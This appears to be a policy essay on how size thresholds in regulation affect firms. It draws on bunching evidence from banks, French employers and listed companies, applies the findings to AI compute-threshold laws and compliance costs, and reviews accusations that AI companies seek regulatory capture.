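In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, although regulators could still apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. It also exempted most community banks from Dodd-Frank's limits on trading for their own profit, and let those with plenty of capital meet one simple capital ratio instead of several complicated ones. Banking Exchange notes that the smallest banks gained less than others because they were already exempt from some provisions. Raising a threshold helps the banks just above the old one and some that had held back their growth to stay below it.

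Later changes have a similar limitation. Regulators set the simple capital ratio at 9% of assets and have since proposed lowering it to 8%, according to American Banker's *Survey*. But the smallest quarter of banks in the CSBS survey already had capital averaging 12.6% of assets in 2024. A housing law passed in 2026 lets more banks go 18 months between examinations. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* that up to 188 more community banks may qualify, or about one in twenty commercial banks.

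Lighter rules for small banks could also lead to more bank failures. Of the 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014, 430 were community banks, and closing them cost the FDIC $43 billion. Jones and colleagues warn that letting new banks open with less capital would make more of them fail in their early years.

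## How firms behave at size thresholds

Some of Dodd-Frank's requirements applied only to banks with more than $10 billion or $50 billion in assets. If those requirements were expensive, unusually many banks should have had assets just below each threshold, and unusually few just above it. Economists call this bunching, and they use the amount of it to estimate what firms expect a rule to cost. This evidence is useful because bankers may exaggerate what a rule costs them, but few would turn down profitable business to avoid a rule that cost them little.

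### When it pays to stay small

Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year and exempts firms with revenue of $100 million or less. Each extra dollar of sales brings in 10 cents of profit. A firm with enough customers to reach $120 million would gain $2 million by growing and pay $5 million for the rule, so it stays at $100 million. One that could reach $200 million would gain $10 million, so it grows and pays. A firm stays below the line if

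extra profit from growing < cost of being covered.

The break-even point in this example is $150 million in revenue. Firms that would otherwise have had revenue between $100 million and $150 million would all stay at $100 million, leaving a gap between the two figures. An economist who knew the profit margin but not the cost of the rule could calculate the cost from that gap. If the gap ends at $150 million and the margin is 10%, the rule must cost 10% of $50 million, or $5 million.

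In real data, the gap is never empty because firms can't control their size exactly, and researchers have to estimate how many firms would have been there without the rule. As *The Costs of Firm Growth* points out, more bunching indicates a heavier burden only if firms' cost of adjusting their size stays the same.

### Banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) applied the method to Dodd-Frank. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets faced direct supervision by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, yearly stress tests that estimate losses in a recession, and a cap on the debit-card fees they charged shops. The strictest supervision began at $50 billion.

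The data are quarterly accounts from 2001 to 2019 for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, nearly 40,000 observations. The table shows the ratio of banks just above each size to banks just below it. "Just above" means within $1 billion for the first three rows and within $2 billion for the others.

| Assets | Before the crisis | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| **$10 billion (threshold)** | 1.09 | 0.42 |
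| $20 billion | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| $30 billion | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| $40 billion | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| **$50 billion (threshold)** | 0.71 | 0.46 |

The drop at $10 billion is much larger than any change at the sizes where no new rules began, so a preference for round numbers can't explain it. The evidence at $50 billion is weaker because few banks are that size and the ratio fell by about a third, compared with a quarter at $20 billion.

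To turn bunching into a cost, Alvero and colleagues assume that each bank has a preferred size. A bank must offer higher interest to attract more funds, so the last dollars it adds earn almost nothing. Stopping slightly short of its preferred size therefore costs it little, but the loss grows quickly as it stops further short. For one bank, the marginal bank, this loss exactly equals the cost of the rule. If *T* is the threshold and *S* is the size this bank would prefer without the rule, the cost as a share of profit is

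τ = 1 − (1 + ln(*S*/*T*)) × *T*/*S*.

The estimate of *S*, the marginal bank's preferred size, is based on the number of banks on each side of the threshold and the assumption that, without the rule, the number of banks would fall smoothly with size. At the $10 billion threshold, *S* was about $10.97 billion, which makes τ 0.41%. At $50 billion, *S* was about $52.4 billion and τ was 0.11%. The marginal bank at the $10 billion threshold thus kept its assets 9% below its preferred size but gave up only 0.4% of its profit.

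A typical bank with $50 billion in assets earns about $800 million a year. The two sets of requirements together would cost it 0.52% of that, or about $4.2 million, enough to employ 52 compliance officers at $80,000 each. Alvero and colleagues call this substantial but well below what banks report. The survey and hiring estimates they collected ranged from 0.9% to 9.9% of profit, and the highest came from a survey of only ten banks.

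Congress eased the rules in 2018, which allowed a check on the method. The estimated cost then fell to 0.22% of profit at the $10 billion threshold, where the cap on card fees remained, and almost to zero at the $50 billion threshold. A more conventional comparison of expenses at banks above and below $10 billion found no significant increase after Dodd-Frank. But expenses leave out some costs, such as the profit a bank loses by holding more capital.

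### Costs that bunching misses

A rule that applies to every bank causes no bunching, because no bank can avoid it by staying small. The bunching estimates therefore leave out many of the mortgage and reporting rules that community banks complain about. Some survey answers include these rules, so exaggeration may not explain the whole difference between the two.

The method also can't show whether a cost is fixed, which affects whether the cost favours large firms. The $4.2 million figure assumes that the cost of the requirements that start at $10 billion grows in proportion to profit. Those requirements cost a bank just above the threshold about $0.7 million a year. If that cost were entirely fixed, the total for a $50 billion bank would be roughly $1.5 million instead of $4.2 million.

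Mergers can hide the effect of a threshold. A bank with $9 billion in assets can buy one with $6 billion and skip the sizes at which growth is unprofitable. If the rule prompted the purchase, the rule made the industry more concentrated. But the purchase also removes a bank from just below the threshold, which reduces the bunching there and makes the rule's cost look smaller.

When compliance costs drop after a firm crosses the threshold, the problem is reversed, and bunching can overstate what the rule costs the firms it already covers. Suppose a bank that crosses must spend $5 million once on new systems and then $500,000 a year on compliance. At an interest rate of 10%, the one-time expense is equivalent to another $500,000 a year, so a bank deciding whether to cross would count the cost as $1 million a year. A bank that has already crossed would save only $500,000 a year by shrinking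 back below the threshold.

### French employers and American listed companies

French firms that reach 50 employees take on many duties, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and face more restrictions on layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more manufacturers with 49 employees than with 50. They also found fewer large firms than the size distribution of small firms predicted, which suggests that the covered firms hired fewer people than they would have without the rules.

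Garicano and colleagues inferred from this shortfall that the duties had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. Fixed costs mattered less, so the burden per worker was not much heavier for a firm with 60 employees than for one with 6,000. *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (2017), a summary by the same economists, gives estimates ranging from 0.8% in business services to 3.5% in transport.

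"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labor rules that start at 50 employees cause a total loss of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. French minimum wages and union agreements keep wages from falling when firms hire less, so some workers lose their jobs. The larger figure therefore depends heavily on how France sets wages and would not apply to a threshold elsewhere.

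The threshold may also discourage innovation. Firms normally apply for more patents when their market grows. Research by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen on more than 150,000 French firms, summarized by the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2021), found that the threshold weakened this response among firms just below it.

In the United States, many rules for listed companies depend on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found bunching below three thresholds:

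- Below $25 million, companies could publish less about their finances and business from 1992 to 2008.
- Below $75 million, they are exempt from a requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to have an outside auditor check their financial controls.
- Below $700 million, newly listed companies have had lighter reporting and auditing duties since 2012.

The rules cost companies near the thresholds between 1.2% and 1.8% of market value, counting all future years. Extrapolating to the median listed company gives a total of 4.3% for the three sets of rules, or at least 2.3% if companies can easily adjust their float. Other assumptions about how costs vary with size give between 2.1% and 6.3%. The bank figures are lower, since a cost of 0.41% of every year's profit is roughly 0.41% of a bank's value.

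Companies mostly kept their public float down by borrowing instead of issuing shares, without changing their operations. Bunching below a threshold therefore doesn't always mean that a business stopped growing. A French employer can likewise split a firm of 90 workers into two of 45, and an AI developer might trim a training run to stay below a compute threshold.

### Protected entrants and discouraged challengers

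An exemption spares new firms a cost they might not survive. In a 2022 version of the study by Ewens and colleagues, repealing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public only from 0.95% to 0.96%, while repealing all the rules studied would have raised it to 1.4%. Many of the companies that might have gone public were small enough to be exempt from much of Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, the rules explain only about 7.3% of the decline in new listings.

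Firms exempt from a rule can gain from it. In the French model with flexible wages, the covered firms hire fewer people, which lowers wages for everyone. Small firms' profits rise by about 7% and large firms' fall by more than 1%, the reverse of what happens when a large firm raises its rivals' costs.

But the same threshold can keep a mid-sized firm from growing enough to compete with the largest firms. Alvero and colleagues simulated the banking industry with and without the Dodd-Frank thresholds. In the simulation with thresholds, banks with more than $50 billion in assets held a slightly larger share of all bank assets, although they faced the strictest rules. Banks with between $10 billion and $50 billion limited their growth, and fewer people founded banks because a successful new bank might eventually reach the thresholds.

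These effects were tiny. The number of banks fell by 0.18%, and the largest banks' share of assets rose by 0.02% of its former level. The largest banks' profits fell by about 1.3%, so their larger share gave them no reason to want the rules. One firm's decision to stay small would matter much more in an industry with three or four competitors than among thousands of banks.

Firms that stay below a threshold mostly have little to gain from crossing it. In the $5 million rule example, a firm that could eventually sell $1 billion a year would gain $90 million in yearly profit by growing, so the rule wouldn't deter it if it could raise the money. But it would have to start paying when its revenue was just above $100 million, perhaps before it made any profit. Ewens expects most listed companies to grow enough to "cross that threshold eventually" despite the cost.

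The level of a threshold also affects how early challengers bear the cost of a rule. If the largest firms sell $10 billion a year, a threshold of $100 million in annual sales imposes that cost on challengers long before they can compete with the leaders. A $5 billion threshold lets challengers grow much larger first, but it also exempts more of the industry.

### Steps, indexing and grace periods

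The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes a single asset threshold as objective and transparent, but warns that it can create "cliff" effects. Lawmakers can reduce these effects by phasing in duties as firms grow. Suppose the $5 million rule consists of five duties that cost $1 million each and begin at $100 million, $120 million, $140 million, $160 million and $180 million in revenue. A firm that could reach $115 million would now gain $1.5 million by growing and pay $1 million to comply, so it would grow. Firms would give up at most $10 million in sales to avoid the next duty, compared with up to $50 million under a single threshold. The largest firms would still pay the full $5 million.

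Splitting a requirement into steps helps less if, as in the bank model, a firm loses almost no profit by staying slightly below the size it would otherwise choose. The requirements at $50 billion cost about a quarter as much relative to profit as those at $10 billion, but the marginal bank still held back its growth about half as far. Dividing one requirement into four equal steps would therefore make banks hold back half as far, but at four sizes instead of one.

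In 2019, American regulators adopted tiered requirements for large banks, replacing the $50 billion threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) reports that bunching below $50 billion weakened and banks grew past that size about twice as often as before. New bunching appeared below $100 billion, where regulators' stress tests begin, and a little below $250 billion, where those tests become more frequent. Because regulators also raised the starting point and relaxed some requirements, the improvement at $50 billion doesn't show how much the tiers themselves helped.

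A threshold fixed in dollars covers more firms as prices rise. At 3% inflation, a firm with $75 million in revenue passes $100 million in ten years without selling any more units. The Cleveland Fed notes that inflation after 2021 pushed up banks' assets in the same way. Indexing the threshold to prices prevents this, but if the industry grows faster than inflation, the threshold still covers firms that are smaller and smaller relative to the leaders. Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the size of the industry, but firms would find it harder to predict.

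Grace periods keep one unusual year from making a firm subject to a rule. Under the $25 million disclosure threshold, a company kept its small-business status until its revenue or its float had exceeded the limit for two years in a row. Such provisions can also make avoidance easier. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau generally used the lowest of a bank's last four quarterly asset totals, so a bank could stay outside its supervision by dipping below $10 billion once a year. The cap on card fees depended on assets at the end of the year, which gave banks a reason to hold fewer assets on that day. The stress-test rule used a four-quarter average, which is harder to manipulate.

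A grace period only slightly changes the calculation for a firm that expects to stay above the threshold permanently. At an interest rate of 10%, a two-year delay reduces the present value of a $5 million yearly cost by 17%, which lowers the break-even revenue from $150 million to about $141 million. A fast-growing challenger benefits more. If its revenue grows by 50% a year from $100 million, it reaches $225 million by the time the firm has to comply, and the $5 million equals 2.2% of its revenue instead of 5%.

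## What AI compute rules require and what compliance costs

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that use training compute to determine which AI developers are covered. The three American laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, while the European law has no revenue threshold. None of the four laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

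### The three state laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets up two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also tell the state within 15 days about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone.

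A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have some duties too, but face no such fine for violating them.

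New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced a compute-based test with California's revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

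The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

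Illinois added an audit requirement in a law that the governor signed on July 6, 2026, and that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer has complied with the law and to assess its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a developer could pass with a dangerous model if it had followed its own framework and reported honestly.

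New York and Illinois both divide their administrative costs "pro rata" among large developers, and how they divide them could matter more than the total. Suppose the work costs a state $3 million a year and six developers share it. Equal shares would be a fixed cost of $500,000 each, regardless of the developer's size. If the state instead divided the cost by revenue, and the six had combined revenue of $500 billion, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $3,000.

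Complying with all three state laws should cost less than three times as much as complying with one, because a developer can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as largely harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. That standard may not last, because the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers and California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

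### Europe's lower threshold

A developer whose model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, though it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and that its rules cover more kinds of harm than any American state law.

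Developers of these models have to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers are expected to write a safety framework and a report on each model, and generally to involve outside evaluators. Developers that don't sign the code have to show compliance in other ways.

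Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 million in revenue could therefore be fined up to 30% of it. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

The state laws use the same compute threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order applied regardless of a developer's revenue and required developers to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests.

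### From disclosure towards approval

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed going much further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared advanced AI models to airplanes and argued that they should have to be tested by outside experts and that the government should be able to block or reverse their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

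The essay doesn't specify its compute threshold, but the framework that Anthropic (2026) published with it does. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. The spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with hardly any sales, which the state laws treat as a small developer. But a large retailer that trained a frontier model and earned little from AI could count as a large developer in California and fall outside Anthropic's definition.

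The framework is also more cautious than the comparison with airplanes suggests, because a developer could release a model without approval, though it could later lose the right to do so. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to their best models would publish a review of it. Among several options for stopping a dangerous model, an agency might halt a developer's further releases if the evaluation was missing, inadequate, or found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, the agency would first have to sue.

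| Rule | Training compute | Revenue gate for main duties | Maximum fine | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | None in the order | Disclosure to government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, or by designation | None | 3% of revenue or €15 million | Disclosure and required testing |
| California | 10^26 | $500 million | $1 million | Disclosure |
| New York (from 2027) | 10^26 | $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure |
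| Illinois (from 2027) | 10^26 | $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | $500 million from AI, or $1 billion in research spending | Rises with revenue | Audited testing, with power to block |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The first is close to what the states already require of large developers, and the next two are forms of audited testing. The last two would regulate development itself and include a power to block risky training, which would be a stronger control than approval before sale.

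According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want complying with it to protect a company from lawsuits. Both conditions would raise developers' costs.

In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord is audited self-regulation by some of the largest firms, and it places no duty on smaller ones.

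Other federal measures also don't require government approval before a model is released. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes an executive order under which companies may let the government test a model for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require companies to give the government access, but they could release the model regardless of the test results.

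### What compliance might cost

The state laws include no estimate of what developers will spend on compliance. The best-known official estimate for the European law, from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, is about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" AI system worth €170,000. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants. The Commission made the estimate before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of testing a frontier model for biological or cyber risks.

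The extra cost of the state laws also depends on what a developer already does. California's legislature found that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them put the required information in documents they already release. For them, the extra cost may be little more than legal review and some reporting. A new developer would have to hire people to write the framework and run the supporting assessments.

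A developer needs one framework and, in Illinois, one audit a year, however many models it sells, so these are fixed costs for the company. Release reports and tests are fixed costs for each model, like clinical trials for each drug, so their total cost rises with the number of models a company releases.

The calculations below assume, for illustration, that compliance costs $5 million, enough for ten specialists at $300,000 each and $2 million of outside testing and auditing. The true figure could easily be several times smaller or larger.

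Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak, and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs $139 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs $13.9 million. Spending $5 million on compliance adds 3.6% to the cost of the larger run and 36% to that of the smaller one.

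Newer chips are faster but more expensive to rent. Nvidia's B200 would perform about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second on the same assumptions, and about twice as many if the developer used less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The table uses an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for the B200. The last row is for the H100 again, but includes the cost of the rest of the project. I assumed that experiments and failed runs use twice as much computing as the final run, and that staff cost as much as the final run.

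| | Cost at 10^26 FLOP | $5 million as a share | Cost at 10^25 FLOP | $5 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 an hour | $139 million | 3.6% | $13.9 million | 36% |
| B200 at $4 an hour | $123 million | 4.1% | $12.3 million | 41% |
| B200, 8-bit arithmetic | $62 million | 8.1% | $6.2 million | 81% |
| H100, with staff and failed runs | $556 million | 0.9% | $56 million | 9% |

The last row is the most realistic basis for deciding whether to enter the market, because a company has to pay for the whole project and not only the final run. Using the whole project's cost instead of the final run's divides compliance's share by four, but that share is still ten times as large for the smaller project as for the larger one.

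The 9% and 36% figures can arise in Europe but not under the state laws, which do not cover a run of 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's proposal uses Europe's compute threshold, but it would exempt a developer with a $56 million project unless the developer earned or spent far more outside that project.

The revenue threshold also limits the burden of compliance relative to a company's revenue. A $5 million bill would take at most 1% of revenue from a developer with just over $500 million, and 0.01% from one with $50 billion. The larger company still has an advantage per dollar of sales, but a cost of 1% of revenue will rarely decide whether a company stays in the market. A testing regime that cost $50 million would take 10% of the smaller company's revenue, which could be enough to force it out.

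The fines are small compared with these figures. A large developer that would save $5 million by not complying risks a $1 million fine for a first violation in any of the three states. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a company might also worry about its reputation, but the state fines alone give little reason to expect a large developer to spend the full amount.

### The price of waiting

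Delay costs money even when the paperwork is cheap. How much it costs depends on what the developer is waiting to do. In November, Amodei proposed a 60- to 90-day wait before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. The developer could presumably sell the new model during the wait.

One way to estimate the cost of that wait is to value the research the new model would have added. Suppose the model would make a company's researchers 20% more productive. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research spends $164 million in 60 days and $247 million in 90, so it would lose 20% of that, or between $33 million and $49 million. A company spending $10 billion would lose ten times as much. Because the loss is proportional to the research budget, it doesn't weigh more heavily on a small firm, as a $5 million filing does. For both companies, though, the loss is much larger than the cost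 of the filing.

The wait's effect on competition depends on which models trigger it. If only models that advance the frontier trigger it, the leading company has to pause while its followers keep working, which helps them catch up. If the wait applies to each developer's own best model, followers also have to pause and lose that chance to close the gap.

Anthropic has begun to bear some of this cost alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rivals that don't wait can use the time to catch up.

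If the same wait came before release instead, a company that had spent $556 million on a model and paid 10% a year for its capital would lose $9 million in interest over 60 days and $14 million over 90. The interest on the $56 million project would be about a tenth of that, so this part of the cost is also proportional.

Lost sales are harder to estimate. If a model earns $1 billion in profit over the year before a better one replaces it, and delaying its release doesn't delay the replacement, a 60-day wait costs $164 million and a 90-day wait costs $247 million. If every developer has to wait, the replacement arrives later too, and the company recovers most of those sales at the end of the model's run.

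A start-up without a product on sale is in a worse position. If it spends $20 million a month, a wait of two to three months costs it $40 million to $60 million, which is eight to twelve times the assumed compliance bill and must be raised from investors. An established company also has to pay its staff while it waits, but it can keep selling its previous model, and may sell more of it while a competitor's better model is under review. Approval before release would therefore favour incumbents mainly through delay. The delay would harm the start-up much less if testing could happen while it was still preparing the model for release.

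### How the thresholds drift

A fixed compute threshold covers cheaper projects as chips improve. If the cost of an operation fell by 30% a year, the 10^26 FLOP run that costs $139 million in the first example would cost about $23 million five years later, and the same $5 million would add 21% to the run's cost instead of 3.6%.

The effect should be smaller in the United States because of the revenue threshold. A start-up that crosses 10^26 FLOP on a small budget has to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it does not need a framework or an audit if its revenue is below the threshold. The states did not index the revenue threshold to inflation, so its real value will also fall over time. Europe has no revenue threshold to limit the effect, and its compute threshold is already ten times lower.

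To address this problem, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department must prefer definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. But it can only make recommendations, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

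Some capable models will stay below the compute thresholds. Developers can make such models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the stronger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the new one takes 5 × 10^24, the new model is below both the American and the European thresholds, even if it can do many of the same things. New York's original act covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing, but the amended act has no such clause.

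The rules only partly cover fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The state laws count a developer's own fine-tuning towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used that much computing power or intends to. A small company that downloads another firm's frontier model and retrains it with 10^23 FLOP therefore does not appear to qualify, even if its changes remove the model's safeguards. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. These limits protect small businesses that build on other firms' models, but they leave some risky changes outside the rules.

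The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, have it make a thousand attempts at each hard problem, and choose the best answer. This might make the model much more capable without adding to its training compute.

Splitting a company in two, as a French employer might do to stay under 50 workers, would not bring it under the revenue threshold, because the state laws count affiliates' revenue. But they count only affiliates under common control, so a laboratory with $400 million in revenue and a rich minority investor would stay below the threshold if the investor did not control it.

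A threshold based on what a model can do would close most of these gaps. Warner's bill defines frontier models that way, and Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense over time. It would be harder to apply than a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate training compute in advance but has to test a finished model to learn what it can do. Companies just below the threshold would have to pay for much of the testing to find out that the law did not cover them.

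## Public statements and lobbying on AI rules as evidence of capture

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Critics have since accused several AI companies of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors. But these companies have also lobbied to weaken or defeat AI rules, some within a couple of years of calling for regulation.

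### Licensing and California's two bills

Altman told the senators that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Carpenter and Ezell write that both observers and practitioners of AI have proposed licensing modelled on the FDA's approval of drugs, but they doubt that it would fit AI well, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product and the possible harms are so uncertain.

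According to the forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, OpenAI lobbied in Europe to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's "high risk" category, which carries strict legal duties. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI was training very large models. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's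 benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed it in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from passing AI laws for ten years.

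### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

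Amodei's main answer has been that the laws Anthropic supports exempt small companies. In a January 2026 essay, he pointed to the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. Those that expect to outgrow the exemption have a point, since they may have to prepare for the full rules. But most start-ups are far from $500 million in revenue.

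The argument resumed in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said anything like this. Baker's claim is hearsay, and even if it were true, it would show ambition but not that the company planned to use regulation to achieve it.

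Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading AI companies and favour their smaller competitors. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. Sacks answered that an AI agency would be like a DMV, the American driving-licence office, notorious for its queues. He said models would wait for approval while Chinese developers faced no such delay.

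Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though food-safety rules probably favour the big chains. The example is a good answer to the claim that regulation always destroys competition. It applies less well to AI, because a city can lose a hundred restaurants and still have plenty, while only a few companies build the most advanced models.

### A slower pace and a leaked bill

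In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators and urged governments to require them at other companies. Axios reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call.

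In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. He argues that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public, and that Amodei wants the government to make other companies do the testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

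Karpf is right that bank supervisors' power over banks comes from the law. But he treats the plan as self-regulation, although Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

These critics soon had a more concrete reason for suspicion when, on October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon,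 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had published in June. The bill looks weaker in one respect, since an option in the framework would have let an agency halt a developer's releases merely because the outside evaluation was missing or inadequate. In material published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic had also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its framework.

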